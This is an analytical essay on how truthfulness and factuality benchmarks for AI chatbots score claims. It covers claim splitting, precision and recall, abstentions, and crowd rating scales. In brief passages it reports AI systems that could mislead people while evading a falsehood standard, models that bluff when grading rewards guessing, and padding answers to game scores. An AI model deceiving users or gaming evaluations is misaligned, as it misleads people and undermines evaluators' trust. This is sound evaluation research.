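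If a chatbot states a probability, evaluators can wait for the outcome and apply the exponent to the gap between the probability and the outcome. An exponent of 2 gives the Brier score. When the evidence makes rain 75 per cent likely, a chatbot minimises its expected Brier penalty by saying 75 per cent. With an exponent of 4, it minimises its expected penalty by saying about 59 per cent, because large misses are penalised much more heavily than small ones. The extra weight on severe errors would therefore reward developers for making chatbots express less confidence than the evidence supports.

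### Ranking ways of saying that there were no guns

The same online discussion included an attempt to rank statements by how bad they are, starting from two 2021 rulings by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Donald Trump had said there were "no guns whatsoever" at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. PolitiFact rated this False because prosecutors had charged several people with having firearms on the Capitol grounds or stashing them nearby. Joe Biden had said that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you". PolitiFact rated this Half True because vaccinated people were significantly less likely to pass on the virus, but the risk wasn't zero.

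One commenter complained that both statements are universal claims if read literally, and that both might mean "very few cases" if read loosely. The commenter thought the fact-checkers had read Trump strictly and Biden loosely, and that such discretion lets them make favoured politicians look more honest. A reply defended more precise grading and proposed a ranking that treats the two topics alike.

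| | Guns at the Capitol | Spreading the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Not bad | "There were very few guns" | "are less likely to spread it to you" |
| Somewhat bad | "There were no guns" | "cannot spread it to you" |
| Worse | "There were no guns whatsoever" | "absolutely cannot spread it to you" |

On this ranking, Trump's statement is somewhat worse than Biden's because "whatsoever" stresses that he meant it literally, whereas a caveat would have weakened the claim.

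The objection was that "cannot" is already as strong as "can never", since both say that something is impossible. "I will not go to Liverpool this year" and "I will absolutely not go" may well both be true, but "I cannot go" is false for anyone who could catch a train there. If anything, Biden's "cannot" makes a stronger claim than a plain report that there were no guns. The defender answered that "cannot spread it" may be short for "cannot, as a rule of thumb, spread it", and that "absolutely cannot" is harder to read that way.

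The 2021 scheme can express this disagreement as a difference in weights. Suppose Biden's statement scores 0 on the strict reading and 0.8 on the loose one. If half of listeners take "cannot" loosely, the statement scores 0.4. If only one in ten takes "absolutely cannot" loosely, the version with that wording scores 0.08. If nobody takes either wording loosely, as the objection implies, both versions score 0. Evaluators could survey listeners to find out who is right, which is an advantage over a fact-checker's unexplained choice of reading.

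The survey would help less with the complaint about bias. The order within each column is fairly secure, because adding "whatsoever" makes listeners less likely to choose the loose reading, which can't improve the score as long as the loose reading is more accurate. But the complaint depends on comparing a statement about guns with one about a virus. Evaluators can't say that "there were no guns" and "cannot spread it to you" are equally bad without knowing how accurate "very few guns" is compared with "rarely spread it", and nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure that.

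### Collman's critique

Joe Collman first objects to the 2021 proposal's name. He thinks a system that meets the standard should be called credible rather than truthful, because evaluators can check only whether a statement passes their own procedure, not whether it is true. Developers who want to pass will train their systems to satisfy that procedure, and this rewards true statements only where the procedure is right. Evans and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by targeting "suspected falsehoods", but they often shorten the term to "falsehoods". Collman thinks the shorter term invites people to trust a score more than they should.

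His deeper objection is that a statement's accuracy can differ from its effect on what people believe. Suppose an AI system says that Steve is the kind of man who would wear slippers to a baseball game. Whether he would hardly matters, but a listener will revise many beliefs about him, perhaps correctly concluding that he is relaxed and wrongly concluding that he is unreliable at work. If evaluators call a statement misleading whenever it makes any belief less accurate, almost every statement counts as misleading. If they allow some beliefs to get worse as long as most get better, a system can mislead people on the point that matters while improving most of their other beliefs.

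Evaluators therefore have to decide which beliefs about Steve matter most, which depends on whether the listener wants to hire him or invite him to a party. Collman calls this a value-laden decision. It resembles the choice between checking a company's costs and checking its profit, except that here nobody has a list of the relevant quantities. Simplified explanations also depend on the listener's purpose, since the best simplification for one purpose may leave out what someone else needs.

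On questions that evaluators can't settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident statements and allow those that express enough uncertainty. Collman replies that when a system known for its expertise says it has no idea about a question, listeners will infer that the matter is complicated or that the accepted view is doubtful. If the system had good evidence for the accepted view, its answer has misled them.

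He also points out that a system can break a falsehood into parts that each pass. If ten independent claims are each 90 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is only about 35 per cent, so a listener who accepts them all has probably accepted a falsehood. With a severity exponent of 4, the ten claims receive a total penalty of 0.001, while a single claim that all ten are true would receive 0.18. Without the exponent, splitting the claim would raise the penalty from 0.65 to 1.

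Severity also differs from harm. Collman compares the claims that the United States has 370 million people and that it has three billion. The second is much further from the truth, but more people will notice that it is wrong, so it may mislead fewer of them. He imagines a developer who can halve the odds of either a large error or a small one, but only by doubling the odds of the other. The two errors are equally likely at first and do the same expected harm. If the large error carries four times the penalty, the developer minimises penalties by halving its odds and doubling those of the small error, which raises total expected harm by 25 per cent.

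Collman says this exact situation is unlikely, but a severity exponent could make it much worse. If the small error has a shortfall of 0.25 and the large one a shortfall of 1, an exponent of 4 makes the penalty for the large error 256 times the penalty for the small one. The developer then minimizes its total penalty by making the large error 16 times rarer and the small one 16 times more common, which makes total harm about eight times as high as necessary.

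### The authors' reply

Evans and colleagues focus on avoiding falsehoods, which they don't claim would prevent all deception. They chose this narrower target because tracing the harm a statement does is difficult and expensive, and because some victims of deception never notice it. They also argue that a little reliable truthfulness can produce more, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user who worries about being misled can ask the system whether a day of her own research would change her mind much. If an independent firm regularly publishes judgements about misleading conversations, she can also ask whether that firm would object to this one. The system must then answer truthfully, say that it doesn't know, or state a falsehood that evaluators can penalise.

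This is their best answer to the example about Steve, because the question brings in the user's own values. An employer who asks whether a day's research would change her mind about hiring Steve has told the system which beliefs matter, so evaluators don't have to choose for her. Collman responds that users must suspect something before they ask, and that a system with a detailed model of a user may be able to predict when she won't. He accepts that amplification widens what a standard covers but doubts it can close the gap.

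In *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), a public question session with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans and their co-authors, someone asked how they would weigh the benefits of greater trust in AI systems against its costs. One co-author agreed that there was a real danger of standards creating misplaced trust, but was sceptical of leaving a problem unsolved because solving it might make people complacent. The co-author put the burden of proof on those who would leave the problem unsolved, and said any secondary problem could get attention afterwards.

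That is persuasive for plain errors about dates, doses and sums, where fewer falsehoods are an improvement even if other kinds of deception remain. It is less persuasive if a system has something to gain from misleading people because, as Collman argues, such a system may switch to methods the standard doesn't cover. Neither reply helps with the severity exponent, because an evaluator who asks a chatbot further questions still can't determine whether 0.75 was a probability, a degree of truth or a distance.

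## How factuality benchmarks turn verdicts into one number

Most factuality benchmarks in use give each claim a yes or a no and get fractional scores by counting these verdicts, so they don't need to define what 0.75 would mean for a single claim. A typical benchmark splits a response into claims, looks for evidence on each one, judges whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts. Much of this work in 2026 still builds on FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, three tools from 2023 and 2024.

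### From a response to a list of verdicts

For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies and had annotators break each one into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. They wanted small units because whole sentences are often partly right. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40 per cent of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. A second group of annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia, so "supported" means that the chosen source backs the claim, not necessarily that the claim is true.

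Annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves passages and a language model classifies each fact. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies FActScore's splitting instructions to topics beyond biographies. It also rewrites vague references such as "he", drops claims classified as irrelevant, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia.

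Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticised SAFE for extracting everything, including "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims about events or states, and keeps details such as the date and place in each claim. It then uses each claim as a search query and has a language model judge the claim against up to ten results. Annotators who compared the two tools' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93 per cent of the time.

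A claim can fail this test without being false. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive on 135. Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged the last two groups into "unsupported", so the search results contradicted only about 6 per cent of the unsupported claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system with web search. Thirteen were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Most of the others were subjective or missing from Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes. A score of 0.55 from such a tool therefore doesn't mean that 45 per cent of the claims are false, because a true claim that the sources don't cover can lower the score as much as a false one.

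### Precision, recall and F1@K

Suppose a response contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, so that its factual precision P is S / T. A chatbot can get high precision by saying very little. SAFE therefore added a measure of whether the response says enough, called recall at K:

R = S / K, with a maximum of 1

K is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full marks. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

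F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and it is 0 if no claim has support. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives 2S / (T + K) when S is at most K, and 2S / (T + S) when S is larger.

Suppose response X has 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and response Y has 40 claims, 32 of them supported.

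| Rule | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 | X |
| F1@8 | 0.95 | 0.89 | X |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 | Y |

With K at 8, both responses have full recall, and X scores higher because its precision is higher. With K at 20, X has a recall of only 9/20, or 0.45, which lowers its score to 0.60. The other response scores higher once K reaches 11.

Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of task, at the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses. This is a sensible way to estimate the usual answer length, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are tested. If a benchmark adds several models that give long responses, the median may rise from 8 to 20, and Y then scores higher than X even though neither response has changed. The median also includes unsupported claims, so models that give long responses raise K for every model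 even if many of their claims are unsupported.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a list of reference facts and measures how many of them the response covers, with optional weights for importance. This is closer to what people mean by a complete answer, because X might contain nearly all the facts that matter while most of Y's 32 supported claims are trivia. But someone has to draw up the list. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) leaves out recall because choosing either K or the reference facts adds more subjective judgement. As a result, a short, safe answer can score higher than a fuller one, which is the problem recall was meant to fix.

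### How finely to split

*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that because all these formulas count claims, the score depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement about Longwood House, a museum on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that few such museums are better, and that this holds worldwide. If the evidence supports everything except the worldwide ranking, the list scores 0.75, while the fourth claim alone would score 0. Overlap can also lower a response's score. If a splitter turns X's one unsupported claim into three overlapping unsupported ones, X's precision drops to 9 out of 12, or 0.75, which is below Y's.

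Even uniform splitting can change a ranking. Suppose a new splitter cuts every claim in half and both halves keep the original verdict. X now has 18 supported claims out of 20 and Y has 64 out of 80, so their precision is unchanged. But F1@20 for X rises from 0.60 to 0.90, just above Y's 0.89. If the benchmark recalculates K with the new splitter, K doubles to 40 and the old scores return, so a value of K is usable only with the splitter that produced it.

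Coarse splitting has a different fault, which is that one wrong detail can make a whole claim fail. Liu and colleagues use a short text saying that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims and keeps the year and the exclusion in the second, about population. If only the year is wrong, the population claim fails and the text scores 0.5.

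TriQua, the proposed alternative, stores the core of the claim ("France has population of 64.5 million") separately from its qualifiers, which here are the year and the exclusion. Each core and each qualifier counts as one unit, so the text has four units and a wrong year lowers the score only to 0.75, which seems fairer. However, TriQua marks a unit as unsupported only if that unit contains the wrong words. If the population figure is wrong and the year is right, the score should again be 0.75, because the year and the exclusion still count as supported even though they qualify a wrong figure.

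TriQua also merges repeated units so that each counts once. For example, it may turn a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there into one fact for each trophy, with "played for Corinthians" attached to both. The sentence would have four units without merging, and a mistake about the club would reduce the score by half. Merging leaves three units, so the same mistake reduces the score by a third.

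Liu and colleagues compared scores from TriQua and VeriScore with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Averaged across the five language models used to run the tools, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.08 and VeriScore's by about 0.09. Both correlated closely with the human scores. The human annotators also counted atomic facts, so the experiment tests how well each tool reproduces that way of counting, but it can't show that small units are the right ones.

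Splitters seem to represent responses faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the response, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But a splitter could divide the same response into ten claims or thirty and be equally faithful.

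There is also no single best level of detail for splitting a response into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on repairing badly split claims, describes a 2025 system by Lu and colleagues that learned by trial and error how finely to split. The best level depended on which program then judged the claims. The paper also describes 2026 work by Magomere and colleagues, who trained a splitter to suit a particular judge and improved fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points. The number of claims in a response, and therefore the number of errors, depends partly on how the checking software splits it, just as the number of errors in a forecast depends on Miller's choice of weather words.

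### Obvious truths and important errors

Adding obvious truths raises precision, just as it lowers a chatbot's rate of negligent falsehoods. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times in a biography can earn a perfect score. Models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text easily reached precision above 80 per cent without conveying any substantial knowledge.

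Recall at K, which was designed to discourage short answers, gives little protection against padding because it rises with every supported claim added until the response has K of them. If X adds 11 obvious truths, 20 of its 21 claims are supported. Its precision rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, but its F1@20 rises from 0.60 to 0.98.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to filter the claims after extracting them and before checking them. The filter starts from statements that hold for almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person breathes", and estimates how probable each claim is given those statements. A claim with probability p gets a weight of −log p, so one that is 99 per cent probable gets 0.01 and one that is 1 per cent probable gets 4.6. Among the sets of claims in which none follows from another, the filter keeps the one with the largest total weight.

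The filter also stops a response from earning partial credit by hedging. Suppose a response says that a tossed coin landed both heads and tails. If the splitter produces "it landed heads" and "it landed tails", one of them is true and the precision is 50 per cent. The filter instead keeps the combined claim, which has more weight because it is less probable, and the precision is 0. However, the score then depends on a model's estimate of what is obvious.

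Irrelevant claims cause a similar problem. *FActScore*'s annotators could label a fact as irrelevant, and the published scores count such facts as failures. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and annotators labelled 14.8 per cent of its facts irrelevant. Its score was 71.5 per cent, but excluding those facts would raise it to roughly 85. Automatic tools tend to count irrelevant claims as correct if they are supported, which is why filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 15 points in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*.

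FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so a serious error can have little effect on a long response's score. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracks the precision of responses that get key information wrong. Their scores start low and rise as the responses get longer and add correct minor details.

Weighting claims by importance would help, but the weights need to be justified too. The paper tries linear decay, in which each claim weighs a little more than the one ranked below it. With ten claims weighted from 10 down to 1, an error in the top claim removes about 18 per cent of the total score and an error in the last removes about 2 per cent. With equal weights, either error would remove 10 per cent. The paper leaves linear decay out of its main measures because it is usually untrue that every claim matters more than the next one down. Like the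 severity exponent, importance weights can reflect a real difference even if no one can justify the exact ratio, such as 10 to 1.

### Letting the worst part decide

In an average, supported claims can compensate for unsupported ones. Several recent tools don't allow this within a sentence or claim. To compare checkers of research reports, *DeepFact* (2026) combines the verdicts on a sentence's parts into one verdict. The sentence counts as contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part, inconclusive if no part is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive, and supported only if every part is supported.

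Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same rule in *ElementCheck*, but they argue that splitting everything removes context and adds noise. Their tool therefore checks simple sentences whole and splits a sentence only if the people, places and other things in it form a long chain or fall into unconnected groups. If some parts remain undecided, it rebuilds fuller claims around them and searches again before giving a verdict.

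Rules of this kind need only a ranking of the verdicts, with supported above inconclusive and inconclusive above contradicted, so nobody has to decide whether an inconclusive part is worth 0.5 or 0.25. These rules also remove much of the effect of how a sentence is split. A sentence with one false part fails whether the splitter finds two parts or twenty, and adding a trivially true part such as "Biden is a human" doesn't change the result.

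The choice of unit also matters when a benchmark averages over sentences. Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims and one is false. If all ten are in one long sentence, its only sentence is bad, but if each has its own sentence, only one in ten is. The chatbot can therefore raise its score by splitting up the sentence, without changing any of the claims.

The rule also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true parts, independently of one another, it will reject about 23 per cent of true sentences with five parts, because 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that addresses this risk. In it, a claim holds only if its parts hold, but the checker asks AI models from different companies about the parts and counts a contradiction only when two models agree. In a sample of 2,992 claims, it wrongly rejected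 2.7 percentage points fewer supported claims than the strictest of these models did alone, but it also caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported claims. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether false alarms or missed errors do the user more harm.

Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, apply a worst-case rule to different properties of one claim. Their benchmark, VeriTaS, contains 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, whose labels range from "half true" to "three Pinocchios". To make these comparable, four language models read each fact-checker's article and rate up to three properties that decide the result:

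- whether any picture or video appears in its proper context
- whether the claim itself is true
- whether it leaves out facts that would change the impression it gives

Each rating runs from −1 to 1, and the benchmark averages the four models' ratings for each property. The lowest of these averages becomes the claim's "integrity". A claim is intact if its integrity is above 1/3 and compromised if it is below −1/3.

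Suppose a post gets 0.8 for its photo, 0.9 for truth and −0.5 for missing context. Under the worst-property rule, its integrity is the lowest of these ratings, −0.5, so the post is compromised. Averaging the ratings would give 0.4, and the post would count as intact. The worst-property rule gives the better verdict on a post that is literally true but still misleads people.

But the scale also expresses uncertainty, with 0 meaning that nobody can tell. A rating of −0.5 may therefore mean that the models are fairly confident of a violation, not that the violation is moderately bad. If one post gets −0.9 for missing context and another gets −0.6 for truth, the first has the lower integrity, possibly because the models are more confident of its violation, even if the false statement in the second does more harm.

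### Putting a number on each verdict

The opposite approach is to give every kind of verdict its own number and average them. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that explores collections of documents and writes reports with citations. To grade a report, a language model compares each claim with the sources cited for it and keeps the most favourable result. The verdicts then become numbers:

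| Verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| Supported | 1.0 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| No citation | 0.3 |
| Source unavailable | 0.25 |
| Not supported by its sources | 0.0 |

Jia and colleagues explain that a missing citation scores above 0 because it shows only that the report gives no source, not that the source contradicts the claim. This reason supports at most the order of the verdicts, not the choice of 0.3 over 0.1. It also fits the bottom row poorly, because a claim can be placed there when its source doesn't address it. In their example, a report cites a source for 15 per cent growth in revenue, but the source mentions only growth in users.

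The table creates an odd incentive to delete bad citations but keep the claims they were attached to. Suppose a report makes ten claims, six with sources that support them and four with sources that don't. It scores 0.60. Deleting only the four bad citations raises the score to 0.72, although readers learn nothing more and can check less.

The same paper has a second table, for checking whether the figures in a report appear in its sources. A figure with no citation gets 0 and one whose source is unavailable gets 0.1, the reverse of their order in the first table. The tables measure different things, and either order is defensible. Still, a report that gains on one measure by dropping a dead link may lose on the other, which suggests that the small differences between these scores mean little.

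### From responses to a system

A benchmark tests a system on many prompts, so it has to combine scores across responses too. FActScore and VeriScore score each response and take the mean. Nomad weights each section of a report by its number of claims, which is equivalent to pooling all the claims and weighting them equally. The two methods can give different results. Suppose two systems each write two biographies.

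| | First biography | Second biography | Mean per response | Pooled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 10 of 10 supported | 54 of 90 supported | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| System Q | 35 of 50 supported | 35 of 50 supported | 0.70 | 0.70 |

P is ahead on the mean because its short, perfect biography counts as much as its long, poor one. Pooling the claims puts Q ahead. The mean is more useful for predicting how a typical response will do, and pooling for predicting how likely a random claim is to have support.

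Papers don't always distinguish between pooling all claims and averaging scores over responses. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which reimplements FActScore with openly available models, describes a model's score as its supported facts divided by all the facts it generated. Read literally, that is the pooled figure, while Min and colleagues define the score as an average over responses. The difference matters most when systems write much more about some people than about others. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the most obscure, so a system that writes less about obscure people would score higher with pooling than with averaging.

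A benchmark can also count the responses that contain any error. Suppose two systems each give 100 responses of ten claims. System C makes a single false claim in 50 of its responses, while system D gets every claim wrong in ten responses and makes no errors in the rest. C has a lower share of false claims than D (5 per cent against 10) but a higher share of faulty responses (50 per cent against 10). A person who reads one response and acts on all of it may prefer D, especially if a completely wrong response is easier to spot than a single false claim.

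Counting the responses that contain any error penalises long answers. If each claim has an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, about 10 per cent of responses with ten claims contain an error, compared with about 33 per cent of responses with forty. This method also ignores how many errors each response contains. Min and colleagues show two responses, one with 66.7 per cent of its facts supported and the other with 10 per cent, that would both score 0 if a single unsupported fact were enough to fail. Counting only responses with a serious error partly avoids these problems, but someone has to decide which errors are serious. If C's fifty mistakes are all misspelled middle names, C might have no responses with a serious error.

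These choices affect how to read the error rates of current commercial models. Hobbs and Hinson quote figures from the company Vectara, which tests how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. Vectara's leaderboard for 22 October 2026 gives "hallucination rates" between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent for the latest models of four companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 per cent, and its older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 7.0 per cent.

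An error rate of 12.1 per cent means very different things depending on whether it is the share of claims that are wrong or the share of summaries that contain an error. When each summary makes ten claims and errors are independent, a 12.1 per cent error rate for summaries means that about 1.3 per cent of claims are wrong. If 12.1 per cent of claims were wrong, about 72 per cent of summaries would contain an error. Anyone comparing this leaderboard with a company's own error rate first needs to know whether each rate is for claims or summaries. The task matters too, because a fact that a summary adds can be true and still be unsupported by the document.

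### Scoring "I don't know"

Systems sometimes decline to answer, and benchmarks differ in how they score these abstentions. FActScore leaves them out of the average. This affects the score of ChatGPT, which declined 14.2 per cent of the requests for biographies, but hardly affects that of the older InstructGPT, which declined 0.5 per cent.

| System | Share answered | Score without abstentions | Score if abstentions count as 0 |
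|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 71.5 | 64.9 |

The order stays the same, but ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from 15.8 points to 7.7. Neither column is obviously right, because the first lets a system improve its score by declining difficult requests, and the second scores an honest refusal the same as a completely fabricated answer.

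VeriScore gives 0 to any response without a supported claim, including a refusal. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure on five benchmarks. After training to abstain when it was likely to be wrong, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 65.6 to 30.2, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 61.5 to 24.2. A refusal loses whatever the answer would have scored and gets no credit for the falsehoods it prevents, so these drops don't show that the models became less truthful.

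Luo and colleagues' method trains a model to judge how reliable each step of its reasoning is and to leave doubtful material out of its answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.6. Leaving out one doubtful claim removes a likely failure from the precision calculation and lowers recall only slightly, so F1@K rewards caution within an answer even though it penalizes refusing to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual grading of short questions with a single right answer teaches models to bluff. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Guessing is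 the better policy under the usual grading, since even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up material. The paper argues that adding a separate hallucination test won't help much while the main leaderboards continue to reward guessing.

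Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

from answering, which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9.

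Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. The cautious one declines 40 and gets 54 right and 6 wrong. The bold one answers all 100 and gets 62 right and 38 wrong.

| Rule | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of all questions | 54% | 62% |
| Right answers out of those attempted | 90% | 62% |
| Points with t = 0.5 | 48 | 24 |
| Points with t = 0.9 | 0 | −280 |

The bold model is ahead on points only if t is below 0.2, where a wrong answer loses less than a quarter of a point. The usual leaderboard ranking is therefore right for someone who hardly minds wrong answers. The table keeps each model's answers fixed as t changes, but if the models were given t in advance, the bold model could decline more questions. Kalai and colleagues think that one model could then do best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, they say, no model will be best in general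 unless it is always right, because each has to answer without knowing the penalty for a mistake.

They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a mistake, which differs between a quiz and a prescription. But they accept thresholds that may be arbitrary, as long as everyone knows them. Their scheme also puts small and large errors in the same category.

Long answers fit the scheme less well. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error based on the number of falsehoods. Suppose a model gives each claim it could make about someone a 99 per cent probability of being true, and the claims are independent. The probability that a biography with 40 claims contains no falsehood is then only 67 per cent, so with a threshold of 0.9 the model should decline to write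 one. It could write ten claims, because the probability that all ten are true is just over 90 per cent. But unless the question requires those ten, the model would get the best expected score by writing only one.

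## Whether ratings of single claims carry more than an order

Yes-or-no verdicts have no intermediate grades to interpret, but other methods give each claim a finer score. Some of these scores come from people using a rating scale, and others from a language model's probabilities or internal state. The scores may only rank claims, so that 0.8 is higher than 0.6 but the size of the difference has no meaning. The differences may also be comparable, so that the step from 0.4 to 0.6 equals the step from 0.6 to 0.8. Or the scores may be probabilities, in which case about 80 per cent of the claims that get 0.8 should turn out true.

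### The same statements on three scales

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had people recruited online rate 180 statements by politicians. PolitiFact had already checked 120 of them, and the fact-checking unit of the Australian broadcaster ABC had checked the other 60. PolitiFact uses six levels ("pants on fire", false, barely true, half true, mostly true and true), and the sample had 20 statements from each. ABC's verdicts fall into three levels. Ten people rated each statement on a three-level scale, another ten on a six-level scale and another ten with a slider from 0 to 100. The raters looked for evidence with a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' websites.

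The raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was between 0.066 and 0.131 on every scale, so raters shared no finer judgement with a hundred levels than with three. On the slider, 35 per cent of the ratings were multiples of ten and 23 per cent were exactly 0, 50 or 100, so many raters apparently had a much coarser scale in mind.

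Averaging the ten ratings of a statement removes some of this noise. The averages mostly rose with the experts' verdicts but rarely separated neighbouring levels. Roitero and colleagues compared each pair of PolitiFact levels with two statistical tests on each of the three scales.

| Levels apart | Example | Tests that found a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | half true and mostly true | 0 of 30 |
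| 2 | half true and true | 1 of 24 |
| 3 | barely true and true | 4 of 18 |
| 4 | false and true | 5 of 12 |
| 5 | pants on fire and true | 4 of 6 |

With only 20 statements per level, these tests can miss a modest difference, so the zero in the first row doesn't prove that raters saw no difference. Still, fewer than half of the tests found a difference even when the levels were four apart.

Merging the six PolitiFact levels into fewer groups made differences in the ratings easier to detect. With the lower three levels in one group and the upper three in another, every test found a difference. With three groups, the tests always separated the lowest from the highest, but they separated neighbouring groups in only 8 of 24 cases. Part of the gain is statistical, because merging into two groups puts 60 statements in each group instead of 20. The ratings therefore support an order between broad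 groups of statements, but they are a poor guide to whether a half-true statement ranks above a barely true one.

The study's set-up caused some of the trouble. In *The Magnitude of Truth*, a talk reviewing this line of research, Mizzaro (2025) reports that the 2020 ratings correctly classified only 63 per cent of statements as true or false. A later study reached about 80 per cent after the researchers recruited raters elsewhere, rewrote the instructions and improved the interface.

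Roitero and colleagues acknowledge that their scales are ordinal, that one can't assume equal steps, and that the orthodox way to combine the ratings is the median. But if one statement gets four ratings of "pants on fire" and six of "false", and another gets six of "false" and four of "true", both have a median of "false", even though the second was clearly rated truer. With codes from 0 to 5, the means are 0.6 and 2.6. In the experiment, means also matched the experts' verdicts better than medians did, so the researchers adopt equal steps as a working assumption.

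That example doesn't need equal steps, because any codes that keep the levels in order give the second statement the higher mean. Each of its ratings can be paired with an equal or lower rating of the first. The size of the steps matters when comparing a statement rated "half true" ten times with one rated "true" five times and "false" five times. The better match with experts shows that the mean is useful for recovering their order, but not that "half true" lies as far from "barely true" as from "mostly true".

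### When raters choose their own numbers

Magnitude estimation, which Stevens developed for sensations such as brightness, uses no fixed levels. A person gives one light any positive number, say 10, and then gives 20 to a light that seems twice as bright. If people could do the same with truth, their ratings would be on a ratio scale, and "twice as true" would make sense.

Soprano, Tapu and colleagues tried this with 120 PolitiFact statements, each rated by ten people, in *The Magnitude of Truth* (2025), the study that Mizzaro's talk presents. The raters practised by estimating the lengths of three lines. The researchers compared the results with ratings from an earlier experiment that had the same design and statements but used PolitiFact's six levels.

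Once combined, the two kinds of rating did about equally well. The free numbers correctly classified 80 per cent of statements as true or false, compared with 83 per cent for the six levels. They matched PolitiFact's order for 79 per cent of pairs of statements, compared with 81 per cent for the six levels. Alpha was lower for the free numbers, at 0.10 compared with 0.22, though alphas aren't straightforward to compare across different kinds of scale.

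This is good evidence that freely chosen numbers carry an order, but it is no evidence that they carry ratios. A test of ratios would check whether a rater who calls claim A twice as true as B, and B three times as true as C, also calls A six times as true as C. The study did not test this, and its analysis discards the ratios at the start. To put all raters on one scale, Soprano and colleagues converted each rater's lowest number to 0 and highest to 5. A rater's 10, 20 and 40 become 0, 1.67 and 5, so the top score goes from twice the middle one to three times. If the same rater had also given another claim a raw score of 5, the top score would be 2.33 times the middle one. Soprano and colleagues describe this step as preserving ratio information, but subtracting the minimum preserves only the relative sizes of the differences between a rater's scores.

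The rescaling probably also explains why the geometric mean got only 57 per cent of statements on the right side here, although it is usually recommended for ratio judgements. The rescaling gives every rater at least one 0, and a single 0 makes a geometric mean 0.

Mizzaro also questions the method itself, asking what number to give a claim that is truer than one already absolutely true. A scale with a maximum can still have ratios, since one glass can be half as full as a full one. But a maximum removes the main reason for allowing unlimited numbers, and about 60 per cent of raters used only numbers from 1 to 100 anyway, perhaps because they were marking out of 100.

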